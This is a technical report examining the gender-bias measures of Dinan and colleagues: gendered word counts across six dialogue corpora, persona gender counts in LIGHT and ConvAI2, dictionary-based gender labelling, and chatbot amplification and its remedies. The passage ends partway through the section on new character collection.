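# Dinan et al.'s measures of gender bias in dialogue data: gendered words, names and classifiers

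## The papers, the data and the idea of a gendered word

Gender bias in dialogue data is a difference in how often, or in what terms, men and women are mentioned in the conversations developers use to build chatbots. In 2019 and 2020 a team at Facebook AI Research proposed two ways of measuring it. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) counted words such as "king" and "queen" in six collections of conversations and in a chatbot's replies. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) trained programs to guess the gender of the person a sentence is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. Emily Dinan and Angela Fan are joint first authors of both papers, which appeared at the same conference in November 2020 (the first had circulated as a preprint since 2019), so "Dinan et al. 2020" can mean either. This report calls the first the LIGHT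 paper, after its main corpus, and the second the MDGender paper, after the test set released with it. Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023), in *Transcending the "Male Code"*, built two further measures from word and name lists in the MDGender paper.

Before 2019, most research on gender bias in language technology was about subjects other than dialogue, such as word embeddings and coreference resolution. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) describes a 2017 test in which Caliskan and colleagues measured how close the embeddings of eight pairs of male and female words were to those of words for science and for the arts. Coreference resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to.

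### Who writes a dialogue corpus

A dialogue corpus is a collection of conversations in written form, divided into turns. Some corpora consist of text that people wrote for their own reasons, such as Reddit threads. Others come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) describe a typical procedure in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. One set of workers wrote 1,155 personas, short character descriptions of at least five sentences each. One persona includes "I have four children" and "I recently got a cat". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona someone else had written, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Neither could see the other's persona. This produced 10,907 conversations, which are the basis of ConvAI2, one of the six corpora in the LIGHT paper. A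 worker may well have played a character of another gender, so the text records what a stranger thought such a person would say.

Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) built LIGHT, a fantasy text adventure, in several stages, which they describe in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*. Workers first invented 663 places, such as graveyards, bazaars and the inside of a castle, and listed who and what might be in them. The researchers took 1,755 characters from those lists, including animals, trolls, wizards and village clerks, and workers gave each one a persona. Workers then wrote 10,777 dialogues, each by a pair playing two characters in one of the places.

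In one of the published examples, a servant meets a king. The king's persona includes the sentence "I am a king of the whole empire", and the servant repeatedly says "my lord" and "sire". The worker who typed those words did not choose the king's gender, which came with the character and led to the gendered words in the persona and dialogue. Dinan and colleagues suspected that workers' biases might enter at each stage, so they examined the characters and personas as well as the finished dialogues.

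### How a chatbot picks up the proportions

A generative chatbot writes its reply one word at a time. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, set out the standard way to train one. The model receives a context x (a persona, perhaps a setting, and the conversation so far) together with a reply y that a human actually wrote. For each word of the reply, the model computes a probability from the context and the words before it. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

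L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the words of the reply, and it shrinks as the model gives the human's own words higher probabilities.

Suppose that after "Yes, my" the people in a corpus wrote "lord" nine times out of ten and "lady" once, and that nothing else in the context helps predict which word comes next. The model's loss is then lowest when it gives "lord" a probability of 0.9, matching the corpus proportion, even without any instruction about gender.

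A chatbot's replies need not match its training data, however. If the program always picks the likeliest word, a word that comes next nine times in ten in the data will come next every time in the replies. More generally, Li and colleagues found that chatbots with the standard training use common words too often and rare words too seldom. On ConvAI2, an extra penalty on overused words lowered the share of common words by nine percentage points, to the human rate. To find out how gendered a chatbot's language is, researchers therefore have to measure its replies as well as the corpus.

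### Words with a gender in their meaning

A count of gendered words needs a rule for which words qualify. The usual rule is lexical gender, where gender is part of the word's meaning, as in "queen", "father" and "policeman". Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, separate this from referential gender, which exists only when a speaker is talking about someone in particular. Their example is "Every son loves his parents", which has no referential gender because it refers to no particular son, but still uses "his" because "son" is masculine by definition. "Policeman", said of a particular man, has both kinds. A program that matches words against a list cannot tell these cases apart and counts them all, and Seaborn and colleagues say that they did not try to distinguish them. Pronouns belong to referential gender in Cao and Daumé's scheme, but a count treats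 "she" like any other gendered word.

Bartl and Leavy point out that, apart from endings such as "-man" and "-ess", nothing in an English word's form shows its lexical gender, so researchers have mostly compiled their lists of gendered words by hand. The lists they surveyed ranged from two expressions to about 120. Bartl and Leavy instead looked words up in dictionaries, where the definition of "nun" starts with a woman and that of "monk" with a man. One dictionary defines "businessman" as a person engaged in business, so for that word they had to rely on the ending. Deciding which words count as gendered takes judgement, and the answer changes with usage. Bartl and Leavy left "actor" out of their test list, for example, because speakers now use it for women too.

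"Cooking" is a different matter. Nothing in its meaning involves a gender, yet in the MDGender paper it appears among the verbs most over-represented in Wikipedia biographies of women. The score behind that list is

P(word | gender) / P(word)

or how common the word is in biographies of one gender, divided by how common it is overall. A score of 1 means no association; a score of 2 means that the word is twice as common there as in the whole collection. Bartl and Leavy give "nurse" as a similar case: most nurses are women, and most texts about nurses say "she", but the word is neutral. A method that infers a noun's gender from the pronouns around it risks getting this wrong.

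Statistical association also picks up words that have little to do with how people think about women. The same Wikipedia list includes "steamed", "towed" and "aground", which seem to be words about ships, and English writers often call a ship "she". A list of gendered words, on the other hand, misses "cooking", even if the word is used much more often with one gender than another. That was one reason Dinan and colleagues gave for moving from lists to classifiers.

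Neither kind of association determines a person's gender. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), which extends word counting to 55 languages, explicitly adopts the working assumption that, for measuring who is represented, a list of gendered words approximates some important aspects of social gender. The English counts depend on much the same assumption.

### The unmarked masculine

Gendered words in English are not quite as symmetrical as lists that pair "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman" suggest. Linguists use the term markedness for the contrast between a default form and one that carries extra meaning. "Lion" is the unmarked form because it can refer to a male or a female, while "lioness", the marked form, can refer only to a female.

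Words for people often work the same way, with the masculine as the default. People can address a room full of women as "you guys", and "mankind" includes everybody, but "gals" and "womankind" refer only to women. The LIGHT paper's example is Neil Armstrong's "one giant leap for mankind". In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) studied "man" and "woman" in novels. They first had to remove the sentences in which "man" meant humanity in general, a step that wasn't needed for "woman".

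The default also affects how people understand words that carry no gender. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a research review, cites experiments in which people took an undefined person, such as "the applicant", to be a man. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for the same tendency in a corpus of more than 630 billion words. Adina Williams also co-wrote both Dinan papers. They compared word embeddings, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. On a scale with a maximum of 1, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead". Words for people in general, such as "individual" and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women, a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions.

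Liu and colleagues also found an asymmetry, and theirs remained after the generic uses were removed. They hid words in sentences from fiction and had a language model fill the gaps. The model replaced "woman" with a masculine word about twice as often as it replaced "man" with a feminine word.

Bailey and colleagues did not simply count "he" and "she" because writers have long used "he" for a person whose gender they do not know. A surplus of "he" may therefore reflect that convention as well as a surplus of men. Any count of male words is ambiguous in the same way, since "guys" adds one to the count even when it addresses three women.

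Seaborn and colleagues use "gender-marked word" for any word that has a gender in their dictionary, so both "policeman" and "policewoman" count as marked. But linguists use "marked" differently, and would call many of the masculine words on such a list unmarked.

### What "bias" means in these papers

The MDGender paper uses "bias" to mean a statistical difference, rather than a fault as in ordinary speech. Dinan and colleagues start from an ideal world in which texts about men, women and people of other genders hardly differ except in explicitly gendered words, such as pronouns and names. They count any further difference that a machine learning model can pick up as bias, whether or not it is harmful. "Pregnant" and "sexy" are both on their list of adjectives over-represented in biographies of women, and the definition treats them alike, though few readers would object to "pregnant".

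Dinan et al. use "bias" narrowly here. In a footnote, they caution that others often use the word to mean disparities "that are objectionable for societal reasons", a phrase they take from Barocas and colleagues, and say that they use only the traditional definition.

The LIGHT paper's "per cent male bias" is the share of gendered words that are male, so 50 means equal counts. It counts only explicitly gendered words, which the definition of bias in the MDGender paper sets aside. If a corpus has nine kings for every queen but describes both in exactly the same terms, it has 90 per cent male bias by the LIGHT measure and no bias by the MDGender definition. If it has equal numbers of each, but the kings rule and the queens embroider, the male share is 50 per cent, but the descriptions differ statistically, which is bias by the MDGender definition.

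In the LIGHT paper, Dinan and colleagues also use "bias" in the everyday sense, for personas they find stereotypical or sexist, and they concede that those terms are very hard to define clearly. Seaborn and colleagues use a third notion, "implicit masculine bias", meaning a society's habit of putting men and masculinity at the centre. The masculine default is part of what they want to detect, although it would be a source of error for someone counting references to men.

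### Which measure belongs to which paper

The three works are easy to confuse because each builds on the one before. The LIGHT paper is the one that counts gendered words in dialogue corpora, using a list that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018 in a study of word embeddings. In the LIGHT paper, Dinan and colleagues describe the later paper as a direct extension of their work.

The MDGender paper classifies whole sentences by the gender of the person spoken about (ABOUT), the person addressed (TO) and the speaker (AS). It also counts gendered words to check chatbot-generated text, but the classifiers are its main product. The data released with it include a list of gendered words and a much longer list of first names.

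Seaborn and colleagues used those two lists, 409 words and 22,609 names by their count, to search two corpora that neither Dinan paper had used: MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, and ReDial, in which people recommend films to each other. In the results for MASSIVE they labelled the measures "marked words" and "names without agent names", each with "Dinan et al." in front. The lists came from Dinan and colleagues, but Seaborn and colleagues made the decision to leave out the agent names, which were Alexa, Siri and Olly. This was sensible, since a user who says "Alexa" is addressing a device. Dinan and colleagues defined no such exclusion and didn't need one, because none of their corpora consisted of commands to a voice assistant.

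## Counting gendered words in six dialogue corpora

Dinan and colleagues compared six dialogue corpora by counting gendered words, and chose one for their experiments. The method requires only a list of male words and a list of female words, so it is easy to run on millions of sentences, but the results depend heavily on which words are listed.

### Where the list came from

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had compiled the list for a different purpose in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. They wanted to train word embeddings that keep information about gender in one place, so that a program could ignore it when handling words such as "doctor" and "nurse". They used WordNet, a database of English words and their definitions, to sort the vocabulary into words that are male by definition, female by definition, or neutral. They then used the male and female words as examples during training.

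A gap in the list does limited harm in that role, because the program can still learn the gender of a word that has no label. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a quiz that asked which of four word pairs was most like "he" and "she". The right answer was a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress", and one of the wrong answers was a stereotype such as "doctor" and "nurse". The program chose correctly 97.7 per cent of the time overall, and 75 per cent of the time on 40 questions about two pairs missing from the training examples. A word count, by contrast, leaves out any word that is not on the list.

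Dinan and colleagues do not say how long the list was. Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the LIGHT paper's chatbot experiments using the files released with it. Those files included 1,049 gendered words, which they credit to Zhao and colleagues. But Dinan and colleagues had merged lists from three studies for the chatbot experiments, so the 1,049 words may be the merged list rather than the one used for the six-corpus comparison. With the MDGender paper, Dinan and colleagues released 222 pairs, or 444 entries. Some words appear more than once ("sir" is paired with "madam", "ma'am" and "miss"), which probably explains why Seaborn and colleagues counted only 409.

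The copy of the 222 pairs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, gives an idea of what such a list contains. It includes expected pairs such as "king" and "queen", "husband" and "wife", and "his" and "her". It also pairs "monastery" with "convent" and "cialis" with "viagra", although both drugs are mainly for men. The misspelt entries "godesses" and "adultors" will match almost nothing, and "hair_salon" will match only if the program joins the two words with an underscore.

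Other entries sometimes match uses that don't refer to men or women. "God" adds one to the male count in "oh my god", and so does "host" in "I'll host the party". "Bull" counts as male, and "cow" and "chick" as female, even when they refer to farm animals. LIGHT is a game with many farms, so if its count used the same entries, it includes some such matches.

### Two percentages

The program goes through the training portion of a corpus and checks each word against the list. Let N be the number of words in the text, m the number of male matches and f the number of female matches. The two measures are:

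per cent gendered words = 100(m + f) / N

per cent male bias = 100m / (m + f)

Dinan and colleagues quote a reply from a chatbot they trained on LIGHT: "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom". Of its eleven words, only "king" is on the list, and "kingdom" does not match it as long as the program compares whole words. "Abigail" does not count because the list contains no first names. So N is 11, m is 1 and f is 0, which gives 9.1 per cent gendered words and 100 per cent male bias. Both percentages would be the same if the name were Arthur, so they do not reflect the mismatch between a woman's name and a man's title that most readers would notice.

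Small decisions about matching can change the count. A program finds two female words in "the queen's daughter" if it strips the possessive ending from "queen's", and one if it doesn't. The LIGHT paper does not discuss this.

The male bias figure also depends on whether the words are added up across conversations before the percentage is calculated. Suppose one conversation has nine male words and one female word, and another has a single female word. Adding up the words first gives 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent male, while averaging the two conversations' percentages, 90 and 0, gives 45. Dinan and colleagues presumably added first, since their caption for the results describes a share of all gendered words, although at one point they describe the measure as a share of the gendered words "in a dialogue", which might suggest averaging. The measure is useful mainly for large collections, because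 a reply with no gendered words has no male bias figure, as the formula would divide by zero.

### The results

The comparison covers LIGHT, ConvAI2, Reddit threads and three other corpora. In Wizard of Wikipedia, two people discuss a topic that has a Wikipedia article. Daily Dialog contains everyday conversations from websites for English learners. In Empathetic Dialogues, one crowdworker tells another about a situation that caused a particular emotion.

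The first two columns of figures below are from Dinan and colleagues. Multiplying them together gives the last two.

| Corpus | Per cent gendered words | Per cent male bias | Male words per 10,000 | Female words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94 | 73.4 | 69 | 25 |
| Reddit | 1.32 | 69.76 | 92 | 40 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.076 | 65.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02 | 59.04 | 60 | 42 |
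| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07 | 53.45 | 111 | 96 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28 | 50.05 | 64 | 64 |

Per cent gendered words measures how often gendered words appear in a corpus, and per cent male bias measures how those words divide between male and female. A corpus can be high on one and low on the other. Empathetic Dialogues has the highest percentage of gendered words, perhaps because people describing an emotional event tend to mention partners, parents and friends, but these words divide fairly evenly between male and female. LIGHT has a lower percentage than any other corpus except Wizard of Wikipedia, but the most uneven division. A developer who wants a chatbot that seldom brings up gender would check the first measure, and one who worries that the chatbot talks mostly about men would check the second.

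LIGHT stands out for how few female words it has, 25 per 10,000 words compared with 64 in ConvAI2. Its male words are about as frequent as in ConvAI2, and less frequent than in Reddit or Empathetic Dialogues. LIGHT's greater male bias relative to ConvAI2 therefore comes almost entirely from having fewer female words.

In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues suggest that LIGHT has mostly male characters because crowdworkers wrote all of it and because fantasy and medieval settings have their own biases. The six-corpus comparison fits the second explanation better than the first, since crowdworkers also wrote ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues, where male and female words are nearly even. But Reddit has neither crowdworkers nor a fantasy or medieval setting, and its male share is almost as high as LIGHT's. The corpora differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate a cause.

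The paper also gives no margins of error. Gendered words come in clusters. One conversation with a king may contain "king" and "sire" a dozen times, so a corpus holds less independent evidence than its word total suggests. Clustering surely can't explain the gap of 23 percentage points between LIGHT and ConvAI2, but I would be more careful with the gap of under four points between LIGHT and Reddit.

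### The odd figure for Wizard of Wikipedia

In Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.076 per cent of words are gendered, or about one in 1,300. The rate is one in 106 in LIGHT and one in 48 in Empathetic Dialogues.

The subject matter might explain part of this, since people can discuss pizza or geology at length without saying "he" or "she". But the corpus also includes conversations about people. For the MDGender paper, Dinan and colleagues labelled roughly 6,000 utterances from conversations on biographical topics as about men and 1,000 as about women. The labels are rough (one "male" example is a greeting that asks about Krav Maga, a martial art), and these utterances are only a selection from the corpus. Even so, thousands of remarks about particular men and women should contain many pronouns.

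A misplaced decimal point seems the most likely explanation. The figure, 0.076, has three decimal places, while every other entry in its column has two. A value of 0.76 would put the corpus a little below LIGHT and mean about 50 male and 26 female words per 10,000. But this is a guess. The preprint and the published version both give 0.076, and the project page from Dinan and colleagues lists no correction. Eaton and Naghavi worked only with LIGHT, so they had no reason to recount the other corpora.

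The male share of 65.9 per cent does not depend on the total number of words, so it could be right even if 0.076 is wrong. Until somebody recounts the corpus, it is safest to leave the corpus out of comparisons of how common gendered words are.

### Counting characters and references

Dinan and colleagues made two further counts for the two corpora with personas, LIGHT and ConvAI2, to find the source of the high male share in LIGHT's dialogues.

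Dinan et al. asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read each persona and label the character as female, male or neutral, choosing neutral if the text gave no explicit gender. They also counted the gendered words in the personas, using the list from Zhao and colleagues. The percentages here are calculated from their totals.

| | LIGHT | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Female characters | 159 (8.5%) | 1,109 (17.4%) |
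| Male characters | 258 (13.7%) | 1,048 (16.4%) |
| Neutral characters | 1,460 (77.8%) | 4,214 (66.1%) |
| Male share of gendered characters | 61.9% | 48.6% |
| Female references in personas | 439 | 1,283 |
| Male references in personas | 1,238 | 1,148 |
| Male share of references | 73.8% | 47.2% |

LIGHT has 1.6 male characters for every female one, but most of its characters have no stated gender, so the ratio is based on 417 characters. Dinan and colleagues warn that the workers may sometimes have assumed a gender for a character such as a doctor, which could have widened the gap. Their totals are also higher than earlier counts. They list 1,877 characters for LIGHT, while Urbanek and colleagues reported 1,755. For ConvAI2 they list 6,371, more than five times the 1,155 personas that Zhang and colleagues collected. Perhaps some personas appear more than once, but Dinan and colleagues don't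 explain the difference.

In LIGHT, 74 per cent of references are male, compared with 62 per cent of gendered characters. Dinan and colleagues take this to suggest that many characters are defined by their relationships to men. One of their examples, the "chief wife", shows how a female character's persona can make the total more male. Her persona describes the king she married, her father, her sons and her husband's death. Counting by hand, I find eight male words in it and two female ones, "wife" and "women", leaving aside "concubines".

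But the totals combine words from all the personas, and male characters mention men as well. One persona, for a character called "men", describes doing whatever work "my King" requires and spending the evenings in the pub with "my fellow men". If many of LIGHT's characters are loyal subjects of a king, their personas will contain many male references, whatever the characters' own gender. The paper doesn't give separate counts for female and male characters, so only its examples support the claim that women in particular are defined through men.

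The male share of references in LIGHT is 73.8 per cent in the personas and 73.4 per cent in the dialogues. This similarity would be expected if workers carried the personas' proportions into the conversations, but it does not prove that they did. In ConvAI2, the male and female shares are roughly even in both the personas and the dialogues.

### Stereotypes without gendered words

Some of the personas that Dinan and colleagues found most stereotyped hardly affect the counts of gendered words. The "daughter" spends most of her time on household chores, wants to find meaning in life, and is energetic and happy, but her persona contains no gendered words. "Farmer Bob's wife" looks after the animals and helps Bob on the farm. Her persona adds one female word, "wife", and no male words, because "Bob" is a name. Bob's persona is about growing food and loving the earth, and it doesn't mention her.

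Counting gendered words can also miss bias in the dialogues. Dinan and colleagues print an exchange between a wife and a merchant to illustrate how a biased persona can lead to a biased conversation. In her persona, the wife cooks and cleans so that her husband can come home to a meal and a tidy house. In the conversation, she talks about dust and how long the room will take to clean, while the merchant wants to set up a booth. None of the fourteen lines contains a gendered word, so the paper's main example of a biased dialogue adds nothing to the male or female count.

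How biased the exchange seems depends partly on the reader. Dinan and colleagues say that the merchant derisively refers to cleaning as the wife's job. His words are "we should both do our jobs", and the wife objects to his tone. I think the more obvious stereotype is in the wife's persona, which gave the worker playing her little to talk about besides housework.

Dinan and colleagues also had three annotators check every persona for unsafe content, since human readers can in principle notice problems that a word list would miss. Annotators who found a persona offensive or possibly offensive had to choose a category (racist, sexist, classist or other) and give a reason. Just over 2 per cent of the personas were flagged by at least one annotator, or about 40 if the annotators reviewed all 1,877. The researchers removed those personas and the dialogues based on them.

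One vote out of three was enough to flag a persona, but no annotator flagged the "daughter", the "chief wife", "farmer Bob's wife" or the wife who fears that her husband stays with her only out of duty. In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues include another unflagged persona, a "shady lady" who sells sex in a tavern and expects to die of syphilis, but they left her out of the published version.

The reviewers, however, were looking for offensive content, using their own definitions, and a mother who cheerfully looks after eight children is not offensive. The stereotype is clearer in comparison with the male personas, in which a father provides meat and a roof and a husband tries to be strong. A reviewer who judges each persona separately may have no reason to object to any of them, even if women do nearly all the housework in the collection as a whole.

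Dinan and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They find the line "I regularly clean and cook dinner", from a girl's persona, stereotypical and sexist, but accept that other people might not notice anything wrong with it. They picked their examples by reading through the data and do not estimate how common stereotyped personas are, so we know only that LIGHT contains some and that these passed the review.

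### Words missing from the list

A count can also miss clearly gendered words. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their lists leave out "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. When one LIGHT character admires "a sultry wench with fire in her eyes", the count includes "her" but not "wench". In the published version, Dinan and colleagues moved their acknowledgement of these omissions from the main text to an appendix.

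Both missing words are female, so leaving them out makes LIGHT look more male than it is. The paper doesn't report how often they occur. LIGHT has about 69 male and 25 female words per 10,000, so if a complete list added five female words per 10,000, the male share would fall from 73.4 to just under 70 per cent, level with Reddit. For the share to fall to 50 per cent, the list would have to be missing 44 female words per 10,000, more than the 25 already counted. The gaps could therefore change which corpus has the highest male share, but they are very unlikely to account for the imbalance in LIGHT. The list is presumably missing some male words too, and it may have different gaps for Reddit, where the slang is modern.

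Even a longer list misses gendered words when it is applied to a new kind of text. A list for fantasy games needs "wench", and one for internet forums needs their current slang for men and women. *From Showgirls to Performers* (2024) continues the list-building approach with a catalogue of 692 gendered terms and a neutral alternative for each.

### Looking words up in dictionaries

Another option is the dictionary method that Bartl and Leavy (2022) describe in *Inferring Gender*. Their program uses WordNet and two online dictionaries, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com, and works as follows:

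1. It checks the ending of the word. Words in "-man" or "-boy" count as masculine and words in "-woman" or "-girl" as feminine, with exceptions for words such as "human".
2. For any other word, it takes the first four definitions in each dictionary and the first 20 words of each definition.
3. It counts five pairs of words in those definitions: "woman" and "man", "female" and "male", "wife" and "husband", "daughter" and "son", and "mother" and "father".
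4. If there are more masculine than feminine words, it labels the word masculine, and the other way round. A tie, including no matches at all, means neutral.
5. The three dictionaries then vote on the final label.

In the first of Bartl and Leavy's two tests, the program correctly labelled 87 per cent of 134 nouns that had either a nearly unambiguous gender or none. They had also used these nouns to choose the settings, such as four definitions and 20 words, so the result may slightly overstate the program's accuracy.

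The second test used nouns from 1,000 random Wikipedia articles. The articles contained 12,643 nouns, too many to label by hand, so Bartl and Leavy kept the 515 that at least one dictionary had marked as gendered. The program got 84 per cent of these right. Members of the research team judged 310 of the 515 to be neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 60 per cent. WordNet alone scored 63 per cent, Dictionary.com alone 61 and Merriam-Webster alone 82, so most of the program's success seems to come from Merriam-Webster.

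The second test is little help with the problem of "hag" and "wench", because the way Bartl and Leavy chose its 515 nouns excluded any gendered word that all three dictionaries had labelled neutral. The first test is more useful here. The program wrongly labelled 15 of that test's 106 gendered nouns as neutral, or about one in seven. Neither "hag" nor "wench" was among the test words, but dictionaries usually define both as kinds of woman, so the method would probably label them as gendered.

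Of the 15 nouns the program missed, 11 were among the 53 masculine ones and only 4 among the 53 feminine ones. In a text that used each of the 106 nouns once, it would find 42 masculine and 49 feminine words and report a male share of 46 per cent instead of 50. Dictionary definitions may be part of the reason. "Landlord", for example, was once a word for owners of any gender, and its definition may still not mention men. This is a problem for a measure of male bias, because treating masculine words as the default hides some of the words the measure is supposed to count.

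For a related reason, the program labelled some neutral words as gendered. It marked "nurse" and "soprano" feminine because their definitions mention women, and "crew" masculine because WordNet's fourth definition describes a team of men in a racing boat. It marked "widow" neutral in WordNet, whose definition mentions both a woman and her husband. The method also does not distinguish between senses of a word, so it gives "colt" the same gender whether the word means a young horse or a pistol.

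For a corpus like LIGHT, a sensible compromise would be to run the dictionary program over the vocabulary and have a person check the words it marks as gendered. That person could quickly remove "nurse" and "crew", but finding the masculine words that the program had marked as neutral would take longer, because it would mean reading through the neutral words too.

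## Measuring and steering the gendered words a chatbot produces

Dinan and colleagues trained a chatbot on LIGHT's dialogues and counted the gendered words in its replies to see how the corpus's male-heavy language affected it. They then tried three ways of changing those words. The chatbot had already been trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. With about 87 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, it is now outdated, and its results matter mainly for what they show about the measures.

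### Four bins and three scores

Some conversations call for gendered words and others don't, so a single total for all the chatbot's replies would hide the differences between them. Dinan and colleagues therefore sorted the test conversations into four genderedness bins, based on whether the gold response, the reply a person actually wrote, contained female words (F) and male words (M). A zero means the reply had no words of that gender, and a plus sign means it had at least one.

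| Bin | Gendered words in the human reply | Share of test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F0M0 | None | 60.65 |
| F0M+ | Male only | 27.21 |
| F+M0 | Female only | 7.61 |
| F+M+ | Both | 4.63 |

The chatbot read each conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, without seeing the human one. Dinan and colleagues calculated three scores for its replies in each bin. Two are the measures they had used on the corpora, per cent gendered words and per cent male bias. The third, F1, measures how many words the chatbot's reply shares with the human reply:

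F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the chatbot's reply + words in the human reply)

In one test conversation, a character has just said that her name is Abigail. The human reply called Abigail a beautiful name and asked, "To what do I owe the pleasure of meeting you?" The chatbot wrote the line about Abigail being king of this kingdom. Its reply has 11 words and the human reply has 15. They share five words ("name", "Abigail", "I", "the" and "of"), so F1 is 10/26, or 38 per cent. A later version of the chatbot wrote "i am the queen's daughter!", which makes more sense but shares only two words with the human reply and scores 20 per cent. F1 is a rough guide to quality because a conversation can continue in many good ways, and F1 compares the chatbot's reply with only one of them. The chatbot's average F1 across the test set was 11.42.

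### An unexpectedly broad word list

Dinan and colleagues defined the bins with a merged word list that seems to be much broader than the single list they used to compare six corpora. If replies are about equally long across bins, then about 1.7 per cent of the words in the human test replies are gendered, weighting the bins by size. The six-corpus comparison gave 0.94 per cent for LIGHT.

The published examples suggest where the extra words come from. Dinan and colleagues place the human reply to Abigail in F+M0, although it has no word like "queen" or "she". Unless the list includes first names, the female word must be "beautiful". Another example labelled F+M0 has the human reply "You are sweet!" Two labelled F0M+ have no obvious male word either, but one includes "I am just a worker" and the other includes "violent". (In these last three cases, the label may refer to a setting of the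 chatbot instead of the human reply.)

Dinan and colleagues say that they sorted adjectives as well as nouns, and they add in the preprint that researchers had compiled some of the lists automatically. If the merged list includes adjectives that writers merely use more often for one gender, the bins mix words that have a gender in their meaning with words, such as "cooking", that only tend to go with one gender. The rest of the measure keeps these two kinds of word separate. With the two mixed, a reply could count as male because it contains the word "just".

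### Does the chatbot amplify the bias?

Dinan and colleagues report that chatbots of this kind amplify the biases in their data. Their main example is the F+M0 bin, where the human replies contain female words but no male ones. Nearly 78 per cent of the chatbot's gendered words in this bin were male, though only 2.44 per cent of all words in the bin were gendered.

The chatbot in this comparison is the baseline, trained on LIGHT without any of the three remedies. Its full results are as follows.

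| Bin | Gendered words, human (%) | Gendered words, baseline (%) | Male bias, human (%) | Male bias, baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0M0 | 0 | 2.37 | – | 88.39 |
| F0M+ | 4.11 | 3.66 | 100 | 90.26 |
| F+M0 | 4.03 | 2.44 | 0 | 77.99 |
| F+M+ | 6.67 | 3.05 | 50.71 | 80.05 |

The 78 per cent figure is weak evidence of amplification. A chatbot that ignored the conversation and used male and female words in exactly the corpus proportions would have a male bias of about 73.4 per cent in every bin, including F+M0, the bin that Dinan and colleagues chose as their example. That is close to the real chatbot's 78 per cent, even though this chatbot would amplify nothing. Most of the gap between 0 and 78 per cent could therefore come from insensitivity to context.

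Adding up all four bins gives better evidence that the chatbot amplified the imbalance, at least by this word list. With the same weighting as before, male words make up about 73.5 per cent of the gendered words in the human test replies, almost identical to the corpus figure, and about 88 per cent in the baseline's. That is about seven male words for every female one, compared with nearly three in the human replies. The baseline's exact share depends on how long the replies in each bin are, but it can't be lower than 77.99 per cent, its lowest score in any bin. The bin with that score, where the chatbot's language was least male, is also the one with the most striking gap.

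It also responded only weakly to context. Its male bias was 12 points lower in F+M0 than in F0M+, while the human figures differ by 100 points by definition. Nobody could expect a chatbot to match that, since the conversation so far doesn't always show whether the next line will mention a man or a woman. But two other models in the appendix did better, with gaps of 29 and 27 points between the two. Judging by their labels, the first seems to be the chatbot before any training on LIGHT, and the second the same chatbot trained on ConvAI2.

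Across all four bins, about 74 per cent of the Reddit model's gendered words were male, as were about 71 per cent of the ConvAI2 model's, although ConvAI2 itself has equal numbers of male and female words. Part of the imbalance must therefore come from the conversations, which are full of kings and knights, or from training on Reddit. Training on LIGHT then seems to have raised the male share from 74 per cent to 88 per cent.

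The program chose its words by beam search, which probably contributed too. Beam search keeps the most probable partial replies (five, in this case) at each step and ends with one of the most likely complete replies. As with "lord" and "lady", favouring the most likely option can exaggerate a majority in the data. In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues similarly link amplification to the generic language of chatbots. They did not test other ways of choosing words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

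### Swapping the words

The first remedy was counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies every dialogue, replaces each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart from a list of pairs, such as "grandmother" with "grandfather" or "she" with "he", and adds the copy to the training data. The enlarged corpus is then exactly balanced for the words on the list.

Swapping gendered words using a list takes little effort, but Dinan and colleagues note that it can produce ungrammatical sentences and depends on a list that may be incomplete. English pronouns are difficult to swap because a program that always replaces "her" with "his" will turn "I saw her" into "I saw his".

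The method lowered the chatbot's overall male bias from about 88 per cent to about 68 per cent. It had a larger effect on the number of gendered words, which fell from about 2.8 per cent of all words to 1.1 per cent. Beam search, which favours likely sequences of words, may explain this. Suppose that "Yes, my" was followed by "lord" 50 per cent of the time in the original data, "friend" 40 per cent and "lady" 10 per cent. In the enlarged data, "lord" and "lady" would each have 30 per cent and "friend" would still have 40, so "friend" would become the most likely word and the chatbot might use neither gendered one.

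### Collecting new characters and dialogues

For the second remedy, Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write new material. Some workers reversed the genders in existing personas, which people can do without breaking the grammar. A king became a queen, and a woman following her father became a man following his mother. Swapping preserves any stereotypes in a description, so the researchers also asked other workers to invent new characters. They gave these workers examples, such as a woman passionate about exploring the world, and asked for strong and diverse descriptions. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones.

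Dinan and colleagues say they left out the male personas created this way, added 2,629 characters, and ended up with roughly equal numbers of men and women. This doesn't seem to match their table of characters.

| | Female | Male | Neutral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original characters | 159 | 258 | 1,460 | 1,877 |
| Gender-swapped characters | 336 | 230 | 694 | 1,260 |
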